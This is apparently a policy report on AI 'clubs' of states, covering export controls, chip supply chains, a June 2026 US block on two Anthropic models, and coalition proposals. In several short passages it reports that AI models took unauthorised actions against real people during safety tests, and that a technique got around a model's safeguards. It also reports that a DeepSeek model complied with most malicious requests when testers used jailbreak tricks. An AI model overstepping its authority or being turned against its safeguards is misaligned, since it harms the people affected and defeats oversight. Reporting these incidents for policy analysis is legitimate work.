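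Access to closed models therefore gives a head start of roughly three to ten months. Many businesses could wait that long for a free model. The delay matters more in cyber defence, where members could use the time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing for this purpose, giving selected organisations early access to Mythos, its strongest model for finding flaws. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) lists 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and over 40 other organisations.

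Governments could try to lengthen the head start by banning companies from publishing model weights. The US government debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). An American ban wouldn't have stopped Moonshot, the Chinese company whose open-weight model is the closest to the frontier.

### Safety methods, warnings and markets

Companies and government institutes develop most methods for testing AI, and they often publish them, which lets governments outside a club use them too. For example, Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Britain said in April it would publish best practice on evaluating models.

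A company can still decide who gets to test an unreleased model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic left the UK AI Security Institute out of pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 while giving access to similar American bodies. The institute had never before been left out of such tests for an Anthropic model. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the company had not publicly explained the decision. Other allies can't count on this access if even Britain can lose it.

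Whoever discovers a software flaw can choose whom to warn, but usually only for a short time, because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that an open Chinese model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A warning a few days early can therefore be valuable. But if members keep a warning to themselves, the flaw stays open in software that they and outsiders both use, and an attack on an outsider may spread to members.

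Governments control access to their own markets. POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI law requires companies to evaluate their models and inform regulators. A club could go further by accepting tests done in any member country while making outsiders repeat them. This would leave the club's own customers with fewer products and perhaps higher prices. Outsiders could get around the rule through subsidiaries, and downloadable models cross borders anyway. A closed market would also hurt some companies less than others. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they probably have less foreign business to lose.

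The table ranks all eight benefits. The ranks are judgements, and they assume that the state considering joining uses a lot of AI but has no frontier developer or advanced chip factory.

| Benefit | Excludability (1 = easiest to withhold) | Value to a joiner (1 = highest) | Cost to members of withholding it | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | 1 | 8 | Lost sales, mainly to China | Outsiders learn to build their own |
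| Advanced chips | 2 | 1 | Lost sales, which matter less while chips are scarce | Smuggling |
| Rented computing power | 3 | 4 | Lost rent | Subsidiaries and resellers |
| Access to frontier models | 4 | 3 | Lost customers and trust | Training on the model's outputs |
| Market access | 5 | 6 | Fewer products, higher prices | Subsidiaries and downloadable models |
| Model weights | 6 | 2 | Little, since most leading companies already keep them secret | A single copied file, or an open model that catches up |
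| Warnings of incidents and flaws | 7 | 5 | Flaws stay open in shared software | Published repairs |
| Safety research and evaluation methods | 8 | 7 | More dangerous systems abroad | Publication |

Model weights are more valuable than remote access because nobody else can switch off a model that a state runs on its own computers. Chips are the most valuable of the three because a state that has them can also run open models.

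### The American block of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States cut off its allies from two of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop exporting them. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of Lutnick's letter, reports that the order applied to every destination and to all foreign nationals wherever they were. It therefore covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

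Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that researchers at Amazon had found. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans. It objected that the government should block unsafe models only through a transparent legal process, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later argued that the Amazon technique had exposed nothing special, because weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If Anthropic's tests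 are right, the block denied allies an ability they could have gotten from Moonshot, a Chinese company.

The legal basis was uncertain. Export control experts told Reuters that the rules don't cover remote access, which is how people use these models. Private letters that require a licence are fairly routine for chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

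The order cut off access for every ally. The European Union had been offered Mythos only days before, after weeks of negotiation (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The order also shut out allied cyber defenders and restricted the work of safety institutes outside the United States. Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) notes that the order came just as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica. A European Commission spokesperson protested that no partner was more trusted than Europe.

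G7 leaders met in Évian, France, that week and had lunch with the heads of the main AI companies on 17 June. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, welcomed the American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the block a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Newsday (2026). He said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and warned that American companies could lose value if they switched off access. He also promised more money for French AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum to set testing standards, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a standards body led by the United States.

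The lunch seems to have been polite. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, told POLITICO that nobody addressed the suspension directly. Trump said that talks with Anthropic were "going fine". Macron announced that a few democracies would work on common standards, with a ministerial meeting planned for September. He had also led talks about giving access to "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

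The first users to regain access to Mythos 5, on 26 June, were all American. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". By then Anthropic had been working with the government on a new safeguard, which stopped the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still arranging Mythos access for foreign partners.

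The block showed that a government can withhold a model from the whole world within hours. It also made such access less attractive as a reward for joining a club. Take the example of ten states in which joining costs a state 2 on balance and full membership brings a reward of 3.6. If members expect to go without the reward for a share q of the time, joining pays only while

(1 − q) × 3.6 ≥ 2

so q can be as high as 44 percent. If a rival supplier offers outsiders 1, joining has to bring in 3, and q can't exceed 17 percent. Eighteen days are only 5 percent of a year, but the sum leaves out the disruption when a hospital or bank suddenly loses a model that it relies on. Allies also had no way to earn an exemption, since the order set no rule that they could have met. It could punish them but gave them no reason to change their behaviour.

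### Sharing safety knowledge or making it conditional

States can limit what an outsider's AI can do by withholding chips. If they withhold safety knowledge, the outsider's AI becomes more dangerous, and the harm can spread to their own countries.

The main argument for sharing freely is that capabilities leak anyway, often without the safeguards. Anthropic warns that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In May 2026 it published a policy paper arguing that the United States should widen its lead over China, partly because a close race would erode safety. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic's paper reported that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published safety evaluations, and that a version of DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94 percent of malicious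 requests when testers used common tricks. Anthropic used these figures to argue for withholding chips and model outputs, but they are also a reason to give these developers better safety methods, provided the developers would use them.

Sharing also brings in more testers. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. AMC Insights reports that in July the British institute found that Mythos 5 behaved alarmingly in cyber tests. In August the institute published a warning that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests. States that had paid nothing towards the work could learn from that warning too.

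The best argument for attaching conditions to benefits is that states that receive everything for free have less reason to do research or report their own accidents. A club could share its incident reports only with states that send in theirs, and might learn of accidents it would otherwise never hear about. Some knowledge is also dangerous to share. A collection of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards helps developers repair those safeguards, but it also helps attackers.

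Withholding a safety method gives states a reason to join only if they would have a use for it outside the club. In the ten-state example, withholding a testing tool that cuts the cost of the safety rule from 3 to 2 achieves nothing, because a state outside the club would still gain only 1 from following the rule and so would not use the tool.

Now suppose that the tool lowers the cost to 0.8. Testing is then worthwhile for each state on its own, so all ten will test if the club shares the tool. If a club of six keeps it and the other four stay out for political reasons, each member gets 6 in safety instead of 10. Restricting the tool to members makes sense only if those four would join to get it and would also accept a further condition, such as inspections. That is doubtful for China, the most important case, because it objects to inspections.

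The case for free sharing therefore seems stronger for testing methods. Chips or computing power would make better rewards because a state wants them whether or not it follows the rule. It is safer to give details of unrepaired flaws first to whoever can repair them, in any country, and to publish them later. At the G7 lunch, Altman proposed sharing cyberdefence tools with all the countries present, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report. Those countries included India, whose prime minister said that democracies needed AI to protect critical infrastructure, but not China, which uses much of the same software.

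## Which states a club has to include

If a club refuses to sell chips to a state that can buy them elsewhere, its members lose the sale and the state gets its chips anyway. A club therefore most needs the states that could otherwise supply outsiders. Which states those are depends on the club's aim. Holding China back requires different members than preventing everyone, including American companies, from building a dangerous model.

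### How to find the minimum membership

A government can work out the minimum membership in four steps. It names the club's aim, lists the inputs that the aim depends on, and finds the states that could supply each input to a non-member. It then adds states until no adequate supply is left outside the club.

An outside supply is adequate if it is large enough, and arrives soon enough, to defeat the club's aim. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that chip production now limits how fast AI computing power can grow and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. A small supplier outside the club therefore can't quickly replace a large one inside it.

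The number of inputs a club must control also depends on its aim. Training a frontier model takes chipmaking tools, factories, memory, chip designs and data centres, and a state without access to any one of these can't train one. A club can therefore stop an outsider by completely controlling a single input, but it needs a supplier of every input to build its own model.

The Netherlands can't be a denial club by itself, although that reasoning suggests it could be, since only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. The Netherlands can keep a state from making the best chips, but that state could still buy or rent them. The United States and Taiwan can keep it from buying them. To stop it renting them, the club also needs either the states where the data centres stand or the home governments of the companies that run them.

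A club may also have to include states that could help it withstand retaliation. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that China dominates critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, and could use them to hold up American production of robots and other devices. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), says that Australia and Canada have major mineral reserves. But China also dominates the processing of these materials, so admitting the two countries would help only once someone had built processing plants outside China. Epoch AI estimates that China is itself 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

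### The supply chain, layer by layer

Very few companies can perform the hardest steps in making AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, places these companies in five states: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield writes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

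| Layer | Leading states and firms | Concentration | Main supply elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands (ASML); Japan (Nikon and Canon, for older types) | ASML alone makes the most advanced machines | Less advanced Chinese machines |
| Other chipmaking tools | United States (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA); Japan (Tokyo Electron) | A few firms for each type of tool | Chinese toolmakers |
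| Fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC); South Korea (Samsung); United States (Intel, and TSMC's plant in Arizona) | Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips | China's SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung); United States (Micron) | Three main firms | China's CXMT |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan (TSMC, ASE); United States (Amkor, Intel) | TSMC leads | Chinese packaging firms |
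| Chip design | United States (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon) | Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power | China's Huawei |
| Data centres | United States (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle); China | About 75% in the United States and 14% in China in 2025 | European Union (under 5%), the Gulf and others |
| Frontier developers | United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google); China (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot) | Nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models | France's Mistral and a few others |

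The figure for Taiwan comes from Geopolitical Monitor and is probably a little high by now, because it dates from a time when the United States made none of the most advanced chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues now list the United States among the hosts of advanced factories. The last row relies on a chart that the writer Dror Poleg made from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones.

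A club that withholds chipmaking tools, for example, needs Japan as well as the United States. If the United States alone withheld the tools that etch circuits, the Japanese company Tokyo Electron could sell its own.

A club needs South Korea for its high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. AI chips differ in how much memory and packaging they need, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, so a shortage of either can hold up production even when factories have spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which already makes far less computing power than Nvidia, could fall to about 1 percent of Nvidia's output by 2028 if it loses access to foreign memory.

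Taiwan matters at more than one layer. It has over 300 chip companies, and the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* notes that they cover design, fabrication, packaging and testing.

A denial club aimed at China therefore needs the five states that Belfield names. No other state could supply the most advanced chips, though China's own firms could still make weaker ones. Rhodium Group considers China the only country with a credible path to building the whole chip supply chain by itself, so a club of these five states may not always be enough.

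### Location, ownership and control

Data centres are harder to assign to a state than factories. If Microsoft runs one in Kenya, the computing power counts as Kenyan by location and American by ownership, and the customer may be in a third country. Kenya can tax the site, inspect it and require a local partner. Microsoft can cut off a customer, and the American government may be able to order it to do so.

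Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that around 75 percent of advanced AI computing power was located in the United States in 2025, 14 percent in China and under 5 percent in the European Union. Adding the members' shares together gives the portion a club would cover.

| Members | Share covered |
|---|---|
| European Union | Under 5% |
| Every state except the United States and China | About 11% |
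| United States | About 75% |
| United States and European Union | Just under 80% |
| Every state except China | About 86% |
| United States and China | About 89% |

A club of the United States and China would cover more AI computing power than a club of the United States and every state except China. The estimate of China's share may also be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for China, which come from the same kind of data, as a lower bound because China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. But Epoch AI more recently used customs records to estimate that China accounts for only about 10 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022, and the United States for 72 percent.

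Ownership is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The total American share is higher, since this figure leaves out other American owners. But owners often rent their computing power to others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, and Chinese customers have rented chips abroad, which are not included in China's share when chips are counted by location.

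Governments and researchers sometimes confuse where computing power is located with who controls it. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) write in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, that the United States "controls" about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power. Their source, Epoch AI, counted clusters by location. The difference matters more for Europe than for the United States, because American companies own part of the small European share and could withdraw their services.

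A safety club that wants to inspect data centres should therefore count them by location, since inspectors need the host state's permission. A denial club that wants to cut off customers should instead count data centres by owner, and by that measure the United States can cut off most customers alone.

### What a safety club misses without China

A club that covers 86 percent of computing power may seem close to complete. But whether a state can train a dangerous model depends on how many chips it has, and its share of the world total is beside the point. Abecassis and colleagues count the equivalent of 231,000 Nvidia H100 chips in China in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Belfield, writing in 2024, put the largest training runs at about 10²⁶ operations. If China's chips ran at 40 percent of full speed, the time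 they would need is

10²⁶ ÷ (231,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.1 million seconds

or about 12 and a half days. No developer could link all of these chips together, but a tenth of them would need only about four months. China also has many more than 231,000, because that count covers only clusters that Epoch AI has identified. Its estimate of chip smuggling implies some two million.

A safety club without China would still have some value because it could cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and an accident at one of those companies would threaten everyone. But its members would accept limits that their main competitor ignored. As the ten-state example showed, this makes joining less attractive to any government that cares about being ahead.

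### Coalitions of American allies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to host most of the world's AI computing power. They propose a loose, informal coalition. They discuss Australia, Canada, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom as partners for the United States, and suggest giving members easier access to advanced chips. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for a similar coalition of democracies.

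Researchers modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over twelve years to find out where companies would gain most by building. In the United States, it would be worth about $10 billion. A one-year delay there would cost about $550 million, more than doubling the price of electricity ($441 million) or losing typical state tax breaks ($338 million).

Most of the cost of delay seems to come from discounting. The model treats money a year from now as worth about 6 percent less than money today, so a $10 billion project that starts a year late is worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06, or $9.43 billion. The $566 million loss is close to the model's own figure. This calculation assumes that all the revenue still arrives a year later, so a company that lost customers to a faster rival would lose much more.

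Building times differ enough between countries to change their ranking. A project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The Emirates rank first and the United States second, but a one-year delay would drop the United States behind Finland, Canada and India.

This ranking is a weak basis for choosing members. The model uses the same revenue for a data centre in every country, but a 5 percent increase in revenue raises the project's value by about 8.5 percent, more than twice the Emirates' 3.5 percent advantage over the United States. In January 2026, cloud prices in South Korea were 23 percent higher than in comparable countries. If that gap lasted, it could raise the value of a Korean data centre by almost 40 percent, far more than slow construction lowers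 it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and trust the general pattern more than any single number.

The Emirates' top ranking is also awkward for a coalition of democracies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend working with the Gulf states without relying on them too much. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026. The Gulf countries together generated only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 1,900 in India and 4,300 in the United States.

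By the 2025 figures, the partners would add at most 11 percentage points to the United States' 75 percent. The case for including them therefore rests on their chip industries and the electricity and land they could offer later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also expect a clear democratic lead to reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. That may be true of the race with China, but Belfield points out that companies also race each other, and the coalition would not stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from competing.

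Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies train frontier models in a joint project modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies get access according to what they pay. The data centres would be in the United States, and the American government would make most decisions after consulting the others. Belfield excludes China because AI has military uses and the risk of espionage is high, and calls a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable.

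The allies would contribute money, talent, energy and, above all, their parts of the chip supply chain. Sharing the cost looked more important in 2024 than it does now. Belfield expected the largest projects of 2030 to need hundreds of billions of dollars, which might be too much for a company, but the biggest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone. The United States still can't replace ASML or TSMC in the short run, however much it spends. That gives the allies leverage, since they could threaten to pool their resources in a project of their own. Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies would carry out that threat while they depend on American protection against China.

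In Belfield's judgment, the allied project would be safer and more legitimate than private or purely national ones, but also the least feasible. The same paper separately proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which has the aim of a safety club but needs only the five chokepoint states, the same members as a denial club. These states would sell advanced chips in quantity only to countries that follow agreed safety rules, and China could in principle qualify.

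### Joint development without either power

Abecassis and colleagues use the term "bridge powers" for countries that have AI researchers, data and some computing power but are too small to build frontier models alone. They propose that these countries build models together to avoid depending on the United States or China. Training suits such a partnership because its cost doesn't depend on how many people use the model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Each country could run the model for itself.

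The partnership would start far behind the United States. In October 2025, the other G7 countries had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, about 7 percent of the American total. Running together at 40 percent of full speed, those chips could train one large model, using 10²⁶ operations, in about 37 days. Staying at the frontier would be harder. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. The European Union has committed more than €20 billion, which would pay for roughly one such cluster.

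Their plan relies heavily on five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. That now looks optimistic, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in June 2026 that construction had not begun on any of them, more than a year after the announcement.

They also claim that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent because it counts, for example, a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California and may not want to leave.

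A club that builds its own models needs a supplier at every layer, and the biggest gap is in chips, because the bridge powers have no designer to match Nvidia. Abecassis and colleagues concede in their notes that computing power in practice means American-made processors, and that their plan assumes continued access to them. The United States could therefore stop the project by withholding chips, just as it could cut off the models the project is meant to replace. The partnership might deter this if it included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and if they were willing to withhold their own chipmaking tools and memory in return. Otherwise, it would give its members more control over their models without making them independent of the United States.

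### An agreement led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement to stop anyone from building an AI much smarter than humans before it is safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they work, considers such a system likely to cause human extinction. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²², and ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 such chips would need about 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one.

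Neither power can achieve this aim alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two governments would therefore lead an executive council and recruit as many other states as possible. They would offer these states security and access to AI for permitted uses, and impose sanctions where necessary.

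The low limit makes the other states important despite their small share of computing power. The 79,000 chips in the rest of the G7 could perform 10²⁴ operations in about nine hours. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third each year, so after three years a developer could reach the same ability with about a twenty-seventh of the computing power. More and more states would therefore matter, which is one reason the draft also restricts AI research.

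The agreement also depends on states with little computing power of their own. To track new chips, it needs the cooperation of chipmaking countries' governments, above all Taiwan's. Belfield estimates that a chip registry could start with reports from only TSMC and five American companies. Finding existing chips would be much harder and require inspections in China of a kind that Chatham House expects Beijing to refuse.

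Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under the agreement, and that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the restrictions later. Those early steps would need fewer members than the full agreement but would still need both countries.

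## How allied export controls on AI chips work

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan control AI chips and the machines that make them through national export rules rather than a shared law. Most of the restriction comes from American law, because it also covers many goods made in other countries.

### Lists, licences and foreign products

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, each described by technical properties such as a chip's processing speed. A company must apply for a licence to send a listed item to a restricted destination. BIS then either judges the application on its merits or starts with a presumption of refusal.

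The rules of October 2022 added AI chips to the control list. According to Converge Digest's *Summary of new US multilateral controls*, they also required licences for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers or chip factories, and they covered some foreign-made goods. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A shipment to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence.

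The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses two main tests to decide whether its controls cover a foreign-made product. One is whether controlled American content exceeds a threshold, usually 25 percent of the product's value. The other, the foreign direct product rule, lets the United States claim jurisdiction over products made anywhere in the world with American technology, software or equipment (CNAS 2026). TSMC uses American machines in Taiwan, so a chip it makes there for a Chinese designer can need an American licence even if the chip never passes through the United States.

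If a foreign company ignored the rule, the United States could fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Losing American tools and software would be much worse for most chipmakers than losing some Chinese customers.

### Why one state's refusal is not enough

Suppose an American and a Japanese company each earn 5 a year by selling the same kind of machine to China, and each government values keeping the machines out of China at 8. If only the United States refuses to sell, it loses 5, the Japanese company takes over the orders and earns 5 more, and China still gets its machines. If both refuse, each government gives up 5 and gains 8, so each is 3 better off. But Japan would gain 5 instead of 3 if it kept selling while the United States refused. The United States has the same incentive, so both keep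 selling.

Japan would voluntarily join an American refusal to sell only if it valued the denial at 10 or more, twice its own sales, because if it kept selling, it would keep its own orders and gain the American ones. A penalty of more than 2 on Japanese sales would also be enough to make Japan join, and the foreign direct product rule lets the United States impose one. CNAS describes the same problem among real allies, none of which wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market.

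Lithography is an exception, since the United States makes no machines that compete with ASML's, and the Netherlands bears nearly all the lost sales.

### Aligning outside the Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments normally agree on common lists of controlled goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has coordinated export controls on arms and dual-use goods (civilian products that also have military uses) since 1996. Each member makes its own licensing decisions. Adding an item to the lists requires consensus, and Russia is a member. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the other members had little hope of getting its consent to new controls on chip technology.

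The older lists already covered ASML's most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, so the Dutch government could keep them from China without a new rule. It has done so since 2019. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) credits the first Trump administration with urging the Dutch to withhold the machines. The lists did not cover immersion machines, an older type that prints with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water and can still make fairly advanced chips.

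The United States imposed its export controls alone on 7 October 2022. One aim, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, was to deny high-end chips to China's AI and supercomputing industries. American makers of chipmaking equipment immediately lost sales, while ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan could still sell machines that the American rules did not cover. In January 2023, after talks in Washington, Dutch and Japanese officials agreed to adopt their own controls. The three governments never published the text of an agreement. Japan's rules took effect that July and the Dutch rules in September, and neither names China as the target.

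In October 2023 BIS widened its controls. Nvidia and other designers had kept selling China slightly weaker chips, which BIS considered "nearly comparable" for training AI models (The Republic of Agora, 2025). Rhodium Group's *All In* observed at the time that American officials were betting that partners would eventually stop resisting and align. The officials were partly right, since the Dutch government tightened its own rules in 2024 and again in 2025.

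BIS also rewarded countries that aligned their controls with its own. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools but, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had adopted similar controls. Without the exemption, these governments would have had to share with Washington the power to license their own companies' exports.

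The main controls now are:

| State | Main goods covered | Start | Coverage of goods made elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Advanced AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools | October 2022; widened in 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Many goods made with American technology or containing American parts |
| Netherlands | Extreme ultraviolet and immersion lithography machines, and some deposition, measuring and inspection tools | 2019 for extreme ultraviolet machines; September 2023 for the others, with later additions | None; the rules cover exports from the Netherlands |
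| Japan | 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning | July 2023 | None; the rules cover exports from Japan |

### One lithography machine in three systems

Two of these systems have covered ASML's NXT:1980i, an immersion machine, one after the other. A factory prints a chip in dozens of layers, and a machine's overlay is its error in aligning one layer with another. The Dutch rule of 2023 covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less. The 1980i's overlay was slightly larger, so ASML could ship it to China without a Dutch licence.

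The American rule of October 2023 set the limit at 2.4 nanometres. The 1980i contains American parts, but too few to meet the usual 25 percent threshold, so BIS lowered the threshold to zero for machines of this kind going to factories that make advanced chips. A Dutch company exporting from the Netherlands then needed permission from Washington to supply a Chinese factory that made advanced chips, but not one that made only older chips.

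The American rule exempted machines that the exporting country itself controlled. In September 2024 the Netherlands raised its own limit to 2.4 nanometres, and ASML has applied to the Dutch government for these licences since then.

A Chinese factory that can't get the 1980i could turn to Nikon, the only other maker of immersion machines, but Nikon needs a licence from Japan's trade ministry to export the models that Japan's rules cover. The factory could also keep its existing machines running for longer, but they need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers. Congress now wants allies to restrict those services too.

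### The rule on remote use of chips

On 19 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security cut off much of the computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

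Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which makes 16,000 units, so the threshold is

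12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100 chips

The limit of 750 H100s rules out training a frontier model, because at 40 percent of full speed that many chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Data centres that share their workloads over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between linked buildings. Running a finished model takes fewer chips at a time, so a Chinese company might still be able to serve customers from many small, unconnected data centres.

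BIS's new rule regulates the chips rather than their remote use. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has bought its chips, the rule treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. This approach may be a way around a gap in BIS's legal authority. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that many people doubted whether BIS had enough power over cloud computing, and that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give it that power. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier data centre deals contestable.

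The rule affects companies and governments outside the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt. Advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now need a licence because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the supplier files reports. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. The same document formally repealed the Biden administration's three-tier system for chip buyers worldwide, which BIS had never enforced.

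### Three bills in Congress

Congress may soon write stricter controls into law. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers were moving to add three export control measures to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Congress had not yet released the bill's final text.

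| Bill | Main provisions | What it would mean for allies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block licences for other advanced chips | Limits on renting advanced chips in their data centres to Chinese companies |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | Monitored chips in their data centres |
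| MATCH Act | Tighter controls on chipmaking machines and on servicing them | 150 days to match American controls |

The MATCH Act would require the most of allies. The version introduced in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would give American agencies 60 days to list the machines that China can't make in large numbers at comparable quality. The agencies would also have to start negotiating immediately with every allied government whose companies make such machines.

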